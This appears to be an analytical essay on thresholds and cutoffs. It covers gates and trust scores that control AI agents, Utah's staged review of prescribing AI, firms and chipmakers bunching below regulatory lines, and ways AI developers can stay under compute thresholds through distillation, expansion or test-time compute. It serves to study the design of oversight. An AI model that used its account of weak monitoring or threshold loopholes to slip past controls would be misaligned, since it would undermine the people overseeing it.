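When Zabolotnii searched for the best settings in hindsight, the weighted score made exactly the same decisions as the gates, so the comparison does not show that weighted scores always fail. For detectors that answer only yes or no, he proves that the two rules agree on every case if and only if the score's threshold is no higher than its smallest weight, provided each detector is the only one to fire in some case. Any one detector is then enough to stop the action regardless of the other results, so the weighted score acts as a set of gates.

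AWS's weighted average can also hide a complete failure on one measure. An agent that scored 0 on one measure and 100 on the other four would average 75 if it failed on accuracy, 85 if it failed on efficiency and 80 if it failed on any of the other three. All of these are above tier 3's floor of 71. Tier 4's floor of 91 rules out a complete failure on any measure, but an agent could still average 91 with a safety score of 55 if its other scores were perfect. The compliance measure, which includes whether the agent respects its guardrails, has no floor of its own, so an agent could reach tier 3 with a compliance score of 0, although other parts of the design might still block its individual actions.

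Gates can catch only the faults that their detectors pick up, and no way of combining detectors can make up for a missing one. Zabolotnii had an AI model from another company write 124 further cases without seeing the gates, and 79 of them were faulty. The gates and the tuned score let through the same 35 faulty cases. Some of these cases involved flaws in the test or faults the detectors were not meant to catch. With such cases excluded, the gates still missed 16 of 62, about a quarter.

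Strict gates also bring back false alarms. If an action has to pass five independent gates that each wrongly refuse 1% of sound actions, nearly 5% of sound actions fail at least one. Zabolotnii acknowledges that refusals can do harm by delaying care or denying service, but did not measure that harm in real use. His proof also leaves out noisy scores, such as a safety measure averaged over fifty actions. AWS doesn't give a value for its safety floor, but if it were 90 and an agent had a 95% chance of passing each safety check, about 4% of the agent's fifty-action safety scores would fall below the floor by chance.

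Gates therefore suit events that a program can identify with confidence, such as a password in a file that the agent is about to publish. They suit rates estimated from small samples less well. A gate that has to depend on such a rate needs separate levels for restricting and releasing. AWS's design has no separate release level for safety.

### Limits on totals as well as single actions

An agent can stay within every limit on single actions and still do damage that no one would have approved if they had seen the actions together. Suppose a customer-service agent may issue refunds of up to $500 without asking. Four refunds of $480 to the same customer each pass the check but total $1,920. This can happen without bad intent, for instance when an agent retries a payment because the confirmation arrived late. Banks face a related problem when customers split deposits to stay under a reporting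 limit.

A trust score may not help, because each refund can look like a success. Marín and Chaudhary work through a similar case on paper, using repeated money transfers. Their overall health index, a weighted average of margins for safety, fairness and stability, stays in the healthy range throughout, but a separate check on the whole sequence blocks the final transfer. The example shows why they treat a harmful sequence as a separate reason to refuse an action rather than adding it to the index.

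The simplest protection is a running total. If the gate also caps each customer's refunds at $1,000 in any 24 hours, the first two refunds of $480 go through, but the third would bring the total to $1,440, so it goes to a person for approval. The gate has to add each amount to the total before the payment goes out. Otherwise, two payments that start at the same moment could both be checked against the old total and pass.

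The operator also has to decide which totals to track. Per-customer totals would miss a fault that gives a thousand customers one wrong refund each, so the agent needs its own total. If ten agents each have a daily limit of $10,000, a fault they all share could cost $100,000 a day, so the operator also needs a total across all of them. Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits of this kind for actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Their layers isolate the agent's program and files, restrict its network access, and limit how often it can call other services and how much it can spend.

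A running total of refunds is a risk signal with a cutoff, but unlike a trust score, it is exact, so sampling noise can't push it back and forth across the limit. It can still hover near the limit on a busy day, as old refunds drop out of the 24-hour window and make room for new ones. This matters little if the gate sends refunds over the limit to a person, because each refund is a short, separate job. For a long job, the gate could reserve the whole amount at the start so that the agent doesn't reach the limit halfway through.

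### Oversight that loosens with the patient count

Utah has begun to relax human oversight of medical AI in stages. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a report in Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, physicians review decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and after that they check a weekly sample. The state's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), runs for twelve months from the launch.

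A count of patients never goes down, so a stage that depended on it alone could not switch back and forth, but it also could not respond to mistakes. The counts are also modest evidence of safety. If physicians found no dangerous error among the first 100 patients, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit would be 0.6%.

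An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, shows more clearly how the state handles failure. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system must also show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board.

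Narrowing the system's permissions again depends on officials' judgement. The letter says the state receives monthly reports and can modify or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), if the company breaches its obligations, the office can ask for fuller reports and a repair plan. If the company can't produce an adequate plan, the agreement becomes void. Either side may also end the agreement at any time for any reason. The office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing, which would allow a return to full review without ending the pilot.

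In April 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The department refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That was a reasonable defense in the first phase, but it would not apply in the third, when physicians review only a random sample.

Sampling also delays the discovery of errors. Suppose physicians check 20 cases a week and 1% of cases contain a serious error. Each week's sample would have an 18% chance of including one, so the first would turn up after five or six weeks on average. Monthly reporting could delay officials' learning of it by several more weeks. Such a slow process is unlikely to oscillate, but it could leave a faulty system prescribing for months.

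A written rule for moving back a stage would shorten that delay by reducing the time spent deciding what to do. For example, a single confirmed serious error could return the system to full review for its next 100 patients, while minor disagreements between the AI and a physician would count only if they became frequent.

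## How firms and traders behave near a known cutoff

Companies that know where a cutoff lies can plan around it. Economists have measured this behavior, mostly from tax returns and company accounts.

### The sizes nobody should choose

Suppose that crossing a line brings duties with a fixed cost F, and that each extra unit of size is worth v. A company that goes x units past the line gains vx and pays F, so it would have done better to stop at the line if

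x < F/v.

If the duties cost $6 million and each extra 1% of size is worth $1 million, any size less than 6% above the line is worse than stopping at it. A company that could grow 4% past the line would stop at it, giving up $4 million to save $6 million, while one that could grow 10% past it would cross and come out $4 million ahead.

The last bit of growth is usually worth less than the first, which widens the range. Suppose each company has a preferred size, and stopping x% short of it costs 0.05x² million dollars. That cost reaches $6 million at about 11%, so every company with a preferred size up to 11% above the line should stop at the line, leaving that range empty. If preferred sizes are spread evenly over the range, the companies that stop lose an average of $2 million each. The public also loses whatever good the duties would have done.

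A cliff differs from a *kink*, where the cost itself does not jump and only its rate changes. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, describes the two as changes in level and changes in slope. Suppose the duties cost nothing at the line and $0.3 million for each 1% above it. The same companies would then choose differently:

| Preferred size above the line | Chosen size with the cliff | Chosen size with the kink |
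|---|---|---|
| 2% | at the line | at the line |
| 5% | at the line | 2% above |
| 10% | at the line | 7% above |
| 12% | 12% above | 9% above |
| 20% | 20% above | 17% above |

Under the kink, only companies within 3% of the line stop there, and no range of sizes is left empty. But every larger company ends up 3% smaller than it would like, whereas the cliff doesn't affect the size of the largest ones. Many duties, such as appointing an auditor, are also hard to impose in small increments the way a tax can be.

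### How economists measure bunching

To tell how many cases a cutoff has moved, researchers need to know how many there would have been without it. The usual method has four steps:

1. Count the cases in narrow bands of income or size.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the cutoff.
3. Use the curve to estimate how many cases those bands would otherwise hold.
4. Subtract the estimate from the actual count.

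The surplus below the line is the bunching. At a cliff, there should also be a shortage just above it.

Kinks often produce no visible bunching. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, examined American tax returns and found bunching only at the income where people start to owe tax and at the first kink of a subsidy for low earners. Only the self-employed bunched at the subsidy kink, and a simple model of tax evasion could explain their bunching. Even clear bunching need not mean that a kink causes much economic loss. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) found clear bunching among self-employed Norwegians but estimated that the tax caused little loss.

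Cliffs have stronger effects. Pakistan's income tax applied one rate to a person's whole income, and the rate rose at a series of cutoffs. For the self-employed, it rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so earning one rupee more added about 7,500 rupees in tax. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied about a million returns a year from 2006 to 2008 and found large spikes in the number of taxpayers just below the cutoffs. The cutoffs were round numbers, and almost 60% of the self-employed reported income in whole thousands, which made the effect of the cutoffs harder to measure. They therefore analysed taxpayers who didn't report whole thousands separately, and for the full group they used the spikes at round numbers without a cutoff as a comparison.

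After a 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks instead of cliffs, the spikes at the old cutoffs disappeared. The new kinks produced little or no bunching.

Yet in the range that nobody should choose, about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed did not move down to the cutoff. Kleven and Waseem use these shares to estimate how much bunching there would be if everyone could respond freely. If only 10% of people respond when it is plainly worthwhile, full bunching would be about ten times what the data show. People who had filed returns before were less likely to make the mistake, so a new cutoff may produce less bunching at first than it does later.

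### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on additional duties when they reach 50 employees. Between 2000 and 2015, these included a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. In tax records from the period, the number of firms peaks at 48 or 49 employees and drops at 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the pattern to estimate what the duties cost. They used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and a model in which the most talented managers run the largest firms, so a shortage of large firms wastes talent. The shortage continues well past the cutoff, as Microeconomic Insights notes in its summary of the study, *Why small isn't always beautiful*. Garicano and colleagues concluded that the cost of the duties was equivalent to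 a 2.3% tax on labour.

The peak at 49 employees may consist largely of false reports. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared two counts of the same firms' employees. Employers declare one count on their tax returns. The researchers built the other from social security records, which list each worker and come mostly from certified payroll software. The peak appears only in the tax-return count.

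Many firms get their headcount wrong even when nothing depends on it, but the share declaring too few employees rises from about 50% to 70% as the reconstructed headcount approaches 50. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumps at a reconstructed headcount of 50, and under-reporting by exactly two jumps at 51. Smaller jumps of this kind continue among firms more than 20 employees above the cutoff.

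Askenazy and colleagues also tested the opposite explanation, that the peak is real and errors in the social security count blur it. Such errors would make some firms with 49 employees appear to have 50 and others 48. This would create a spike at 48 of firms that seem to over-report by one, but there is no such spike.

Firms can avoid a legal duty by understating their headcount because other people rely on the declared figure. The duty to set up a works council legally depended on a firm's full-time-equivalent staff, not the headcount it declared. Yet the share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared headcount reached 50, and did not jump when full-time-equivalent staff reached 50. Askenazy and colleagues suggest this was because unions could look up the declared figure, which was public, but not the payroll details needed to check it. The figure rarely affected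 a firm's taxes, so the tax authorities also had little reason to check it.

A headcount can be hard to settle even when everyone counts honestly. In one dispute over profit-sharing for 2005, the works council's auditor counted 50.31 workers for November 2004 and the employer's auditor counted 49.98. France's highest civil court ruled for the workers in June 2017.

If much of the peak is under-reporting, estimates that treat it as lost growth are probably too high. Garicano and colleagues put the loss at 3.4% of French GDP, according to Askenazy and colleagues, whose own comparison suggests a smaller cost. Firms that declared just under 50 employees made about €6,400 of profit per employee, and firms above the threshold made about €5,300. For a firm of 50, the difference is about €55,000 a year. Works councils and profit-sharing account for roughly €40,000 of that, much of which goes to the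 workers.

Their evidence on growth is less conclusive. Firms that declared 49 employees later added about as many real workers as firms just above the cutoff. But those that under-declared had been growing faster beforehand, so they may still have slowed down. Garicano and colleagues had also checked their results against a headcount based on social security records. The cutoff probably holds some firms back, though fewer than the tax records suggest.

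### American companies worth just under $75 million

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting and have an outside auditor check the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies with a *public float* (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. A company measures its float once a year, on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter.

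Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, looked at what exempt companies did to stay exempt. They compared exempt companies with somewhat larger ones already under the stricter rules, for which the $75 million line mattered little because leaving the stricter class was much harder than entering it. They measured how the gap between the two groups changed after the law, which removes any difference that existed all along, such as smaller companies investing less.

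The sample had 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year. After the law, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below the cutoff a year later, relative to the comparison group. Across the whole sample, 77% were below it.

Some of the responses were real economic changes. Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies, and they reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%. They were also more likely to pay out cash to shareholders, which lowers the share price.

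Exempt companies also seem to have timed other responses to the measurement date. In the second quarter, the share of bad news in their announcements rose by 29 percentage points relative to the comparison, though this result rests on only 175 company-quarters. They were also 5.4 percentage points less likely to report higher earnings in that quarter, and their earnings rebounded in the next. A company that had really become less profitable would probably not recover that quickly.

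Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, studied how the duties affected the companies that had to comply. Companies just above the line may differ in other ways from those just below it if some have chosen their side. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, explains how Iliev dealt with this problem. He used the 2002 float of 301 companies to predict which side each would be on in 2004, because companies could not have manipulated their 2002 figures in response to a rule that did not yet exist. He found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative but imposed real costs, and on balance it lowered the market value of small companies.

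Dharmapala's count suggests that not many companies held down their float to stay below the $75 million cutoff. He collected floats from company filings for 1993 to 2015 and found no bunching at the cutoff before the law. From 2003 on, there were 151 more observations just below the cutoff than the 1,121 he expected, an excess of 13%. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010, when Congress made small companies' exemption from the auditor's check permanent. He estimates that companies lowered their float by at most about $1.2 million, or 1.6% of the cutoff.

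Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, draw a different conclusion from similar data. They found bunching at the $75 million cutoff and also at $25 million and $700 million. They estimate that the disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. They also disagree with Gao and colleagues about how companies stayed small, finding that those near the cutoffs mainly replaced shares with debt and did not change their operations.

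The dispute over cost arises because bunching measures only F/v, the cost of the duties divided by the value to a company of each 1% of size. If companies shrink by up to 6% and each 1% is worth $1 million, the duties cost about $6 million. If each 1% is worth only $100,000, they cost about $600,000. Ewens and colleagues take this value from earlier estimates of what it costs a company to carry the wrong amount of debt. Dharmapala leaves the value unspecified and notes that weak bunching could mean either that the duties cost little or that avoiding them costs a lot.

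Direct figures on spending avoid the problem but have other limitations. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that companies without an exemption paid 19% more to comply than exempt ones. It says its sample of 96 companies does not represent companies in general. Larger companies would pay more for an audit anyway, so the exemption can't explain the whole difference.

### Splitting one large case into several small ones

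French employers changed what they reported, and some American companies changed their investment. A third response is to split one large case into pieces that each fall below the cutoff. Each piece is real, and reports of it can be accurate.

Cash deposits are the standard example. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury. Someone with $27,000 in cash can avoid this report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. The total is unchanged, so an honest recount of each deposit, the kind of check that exposed the French under-reporting, would find nothing wrong.

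To counter splitting, banks must add together all deposits a customer makes on the same day and report suspicious patterns that span longer periods. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is legal.

Rules against splitting can catch harmless people. A shop may deposit $9,000 every evening because its insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash on the premises. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of investigations into split deposits and found that the money had come from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Looking for many deposits just below the line is a good way to find splitting, but it doesn't show whether the money came from crime.

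Rules for AI developers have the same weakness if they apply to each company separately, because a developer could in principle split a training project between two subsidiaries. Applying the threshold to the combined total for all companies under common control would prevent this, provided the regulator can find out who controls whom.

### Chips designed to fit an export rule

A manufacturer can also design a product to fall just below a cutoff. In October 2022, the United States began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312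 × 16 = 4,992.

Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, the H100:

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 |

The H800 scored more than three times the processing limit but needed no licence, because its links to other chips were slow enough. When a rule applies only to chips that meet two conditions, a manufacturer can avoid it by dropping whichever is easier to give up. Slower links make it harder to train a large model across many chips, but engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

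In October 2023, the US government dropped link speed from the metric, so any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. It also added *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips that each scored below the limit. A chip with a score of 2,400 or more was covered if its density was at least 1.6, and a chip with a score of 1,600 or more if its density was at least 3.2.

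Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score is 2,368, 1.3% below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, so it avoided both tests. Its links run at the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, since the rule no longer counted link speed. It also reads from memory faster than the H100, which helps when a finished model is answering questions. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

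Nvidia's redesigns changed the chips themselves, not just what was reported about them. The H20 is much slower at calculation than the H100, so the second rule did change what China could buy. The first rule changed much less, because the measure Nvidia had to lower was only loosely tied to what the government cared about. Heim and Koessler's argument that training compute is hard to game depends on a closer link, in which using less compute makes a model less capable.

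### The magnet effect

People trying to avoid the effects of a cutoff can also make it more likely to be reached. Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, which stop trading when prices move too far in a day, to give investors time to think. But an investor who expects trading to stop may sell early to avoid being stuck with the shares. Those sales push the price closer to the cutoff, which gives other investors more reason to sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

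Suppose that being locked in would cost an investor L, that selling early costs c, and that the chance of a halt is p. Selling early pays if

pL > c.

The chance p of reaching the cutoff depends on how far away it is. If prices move randomly, with a standard deviation of σ over the rest of the day, the chance that they fall at least x points at some time in that period is twice the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −x/σ. When σ is 2 points, the chance of reaching the cutoff is 0.3% if it is 6 points away, 32% at 2 points and 62% at 1 point. An investor for whom a lock-in costs five times as much as an early sale would wait at 6 points and sell at 2 points or 1 point.

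China's stock-market circuit breaker, which took effect on 1 January 2016, had two thresholds only 2 percentage points apart. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

The breaker fired on the first trading day, 4 January. The index took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%. After the pause, it fell the remaining 2 percentage points in about six minutes, roughly nine times as fast. On 7 January, the index reached the first level within 15 minutes of the opening and the second within about two minutes of the restart, after only about a quarter of an hour of trading in all. That evening the regulator suspended the breaker, saying it had done more harm than good and had produced a magnet effect.

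Two days are not much evidence, and investors had other reasons to sell. Data published on 4 January showed weak manufacturing, the central bank was letting the currency fall, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Orders that built up during each pause could also have made prices drop quickly afterwards. Without the breaker, the index still closed down 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January.

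Looking only at days when a circuit breaker fired can also mislead, because the price must have been moving towards the cutoff on those days, whether or not the cutoff influenced it. A fair test has to include the days when the price came close and turned back.

Studies disagree on whether price limits pull prices toward them. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, used five-minute prices from Taiwan, where a share price could move no more than 7% a day. Prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for a similar effect near the lower limit was weak. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no such pull in Spain. One possible reason is that reaching a limit there led to an auction of about five minutes, after which trading resumed, so investors had little reason to rush to trade beforehand.

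American experience also counts against a strong effect. The US market pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, pauses again at 13% and closes at 20%. The first pause was triggered on four days in March 2020, and the index did not reach the second level on any of them. Those levels are 6 percentage points apart, not 2, so the comparison fits the theory that a cutoff has a stronger pull when it is close and the lock-in is long.

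The operator of an AI agent could face the same choice as those investors. Suppose the agent's score is just above the cutoff, there is a 20% chance that it will lose its tools this week, and losing them would cost $5,000 in delayed work. Rushing the remaining jobs through now is worthwhile if it costs less than $1,000. Rushed jobs are also more likely to go wrong and lower the score. If the restriction only required a person to approve write actions, and the delays cost $500, rushing would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $100.

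## Compute and capability thresholds for AI developers

AI developers can plan around a compute threshold much as French employers planned around the 50-employee threshold. The benefit of staying below it depends on which duties begin there.

### The cutoffs in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's 10²⁵. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A *large frontier developer* is one that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The department must send the legislature its first recommendations on these definitions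 by 1 January 2027.

New York's law takes effect the same day and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois has also passed a law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says California's law inspired both. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

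Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original counts as a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

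The rule is relative, so it becomes more lenient as the original model gets larger. A company could add 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ and stay under the one-third limit, although a new model trained with that much added compute alone would be at nine times the European threshold. California's wording appears to cover only developers that themselves used enough compute to meet the 10²⁶ threshold, so most companies that adapt a frontier model are not frontier developers.

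### How steep each cliff is

Little changes for a developer that crosses only California's compute threshold. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it has to publish a high-level transparency report explaining whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that would kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for what the developer discloses, so one that does very little could in principle comply by saying so.

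The revenue threshold matters more. Lawmakers raised it from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill. According to the National Law Review, a large frontier developer has to write, publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it at least once a year. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company above the threshold. In the EU, fines can reach 3% of global turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

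These differences affect how many developers would want to stay below each line. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $100 million, or $1 million for each 1% of compute. Suppose the extra compute is worth what it costs. If California's report costs $100,000 to prepare, only developers planning to go less than 0.1% over the line would do better to stop at it. At the European line, 1% of compute costs about $100,000, so if the duties there cost $3 million, developers planning to go up to 30% over would do better to stop. These compliance costs are invented, but developers probably have a much stronger reason to stay below the EU's line than California's.

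A revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a start-up with billions in investment but no sales could train a model at 10²⁷ FLOP and California would require only the high-level report from it. Counting affiliates' revenue does at least stop a large company from avoiding the heavier duties by moving its training into a small subsidiary.

### Powerful models below the line

Several techniques make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four of them and propose a counting rule for each. They describe gaps in the EU AI Act and in Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

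**Fine-tuning** usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Counting all of it would be impractical, since Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama at the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive the figure from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is compute. Error varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a fall of 2%, which requires

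0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, or 14.4% more.

The 15% rule creates its own small cliff. If a developer fine-tunes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP using another 14% of that compute, the real total is 1.03 × 10²⁶, but the official count stays at 9 × 10²⁵. If it uses 16% instead, the official count jumps to 1.04 × 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a model's results with 0.1% to 1% of its original compute, so even a small amount of fine-tuning is not always harmless. California avoids both problems by counting all the fine-tuning a developer does.

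**Distillation** trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos group it with two similar techniques from reinforcement learning, in which trained agents help train a new one. They estimate that these techniques can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student.

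The tenfold figure seems high for a developer trying to build the most capable model yet, which is the case that matters most. Some of the evidence is only about model size. The student model TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that doesn't show it is equally capable. Where Pistillo and Villalobos compare language models at equal performance, the best distilled ones needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. In reinforcement learning, reusing an earlier agent cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match that agent, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it, as such a developer would want to do.

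One proposed remedy is for the law to cover every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in Europe. At the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, so regulators could have kept track of them. But distillation is cheap, and a team of six built one of the best-known early distilled models, so the number of organisations could grow quickly.

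The EU already catches some distillation, because its total includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters writes all 10 trillion tokens on which a student with 50 billion parameters trains:

- training the student: 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
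- generating the data: 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 10²⁵ FLOP

The total is 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, although the student's own training is well below it. If the teacher generated only a tenth of the tokens, the total would be 4 × 10²⁴ and the student would fall below the threshold.

**Model expansion** adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it already works. In published experiments, this has saved 20% to 76% of training compute, mostly with models far smaller than those the laws target. The EU counts compute cumulatively, so a model trained with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and expanded with another 7 × 10²⁴ would probably exceed its threshold. A model trained with only 7 × 10²⁴ in total would stay below the threshold, even if expansion made it perform like one trained from scratch with 1.4 × 10²⁵. Pistillo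 and Villalobos would therefore lower the European threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁴, or to 2 × 10²⁴ if regulators want to allow for the largest savings.

**More computing at the time of use** can replace additional training. For example, a model can write many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing per answer improves results about as much as 100 times more training. Gains then usually level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more computing per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. Neither the AI Act nor the American executive order counted computing at the time of use.

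One proposal is to convert the extra computing used to run a model into its training equivalent. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it produces. If its developer raises that to 10¹⁴, the model would count as having used 10²⁶ FLOP in training, ten times the European threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would use this route, because every answer would take more compute. On their figures, training at 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ saves about 10²⁶ FLOP but adds about 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, so the saving is gone after about a trillion tokens. A popular chatbot would generate that many quickly. But someone who wanted a powerful model for a few thousand hard problems, such as finding ways into a particular network, would never come close, so the extra compute is a weak safeguard against the uses that worry regulators most.

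| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed rule | Resulting European threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not estimated | Count it above 15% of the original compute | 10²⁵ |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 10 times | Lower the threshold, or cover students of covered teachers | 10²⁴ |
| Expansion | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold | 5 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁴ |
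| More computing per answer | About 100 times | Convert the excess to training compute | 10²⁵ |

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates of the compute savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. A regulator would also need a rule for models that combine several techniques. Multiplying the savings from each technique would probably overstate the combined effect, since two techniques may save the same compute. Regulators would also have to know how each developer made its model, whereas a plain compute count requires only the total compute used.

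### Gaming and drift

Developers ordinarily use all four techniques to save money. Using them to stay under a threshold is gaming. If a developer would have made the same model without the law, the model falls below the threshold because of *drift*, a gradual change in how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will miss new models that are just as powerful as older ones but took less compute to train. It says efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁵ after 53 months. If efficiency doubled every eight months, the same drop would take 27 months.

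Drift can also make a threshold too low. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more models cross the threshold over time as computing gets cheaper and investment grows. A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient new models while still covering large but ordinary ones. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes a choice between regulating relatively benign models and missing dangerous ones, but drift can lead a regulator to do both.

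Anthropic appears to be an example of drift. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the company's models that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which he attributed to efficiency. A law with a 10²⁶ threshold therefore misses most of a leading developer's recent models. It would be odd to call this gaming, because Anthropic has drawn attention to the gap and supports a lower threshold. California still requires a large developer that has trained even one model above the threshold to publish a risk framework, but not every model it releases has to be covered.

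Counting rules can reduce gaming, but they do little about drift caused by better data or training methods, because developers can't say how much compute those improvements saved. Addressing drift requires a different number or a different kind of threshold. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reports that a bill introduced in December 2026 targets the five fastest-moving labs and limits the share of computing they can devote to AI that improves itself. Unlike a fixed threshold, a ranking doesn't become outdated as efficiency improves. But a lab's rank can oscillate because it depends on the lab's rivals. If the fifth and sixth labs are about equally fast, measurement noise could swap them at every update.

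### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Anthropic's case for a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold follows from McCandlish's figures. If efficient methods can produce a leading model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a law meant to cover the most capable models needs a threshold below that. A lower threshold would also take longer to become outdated as efficiency improves further.

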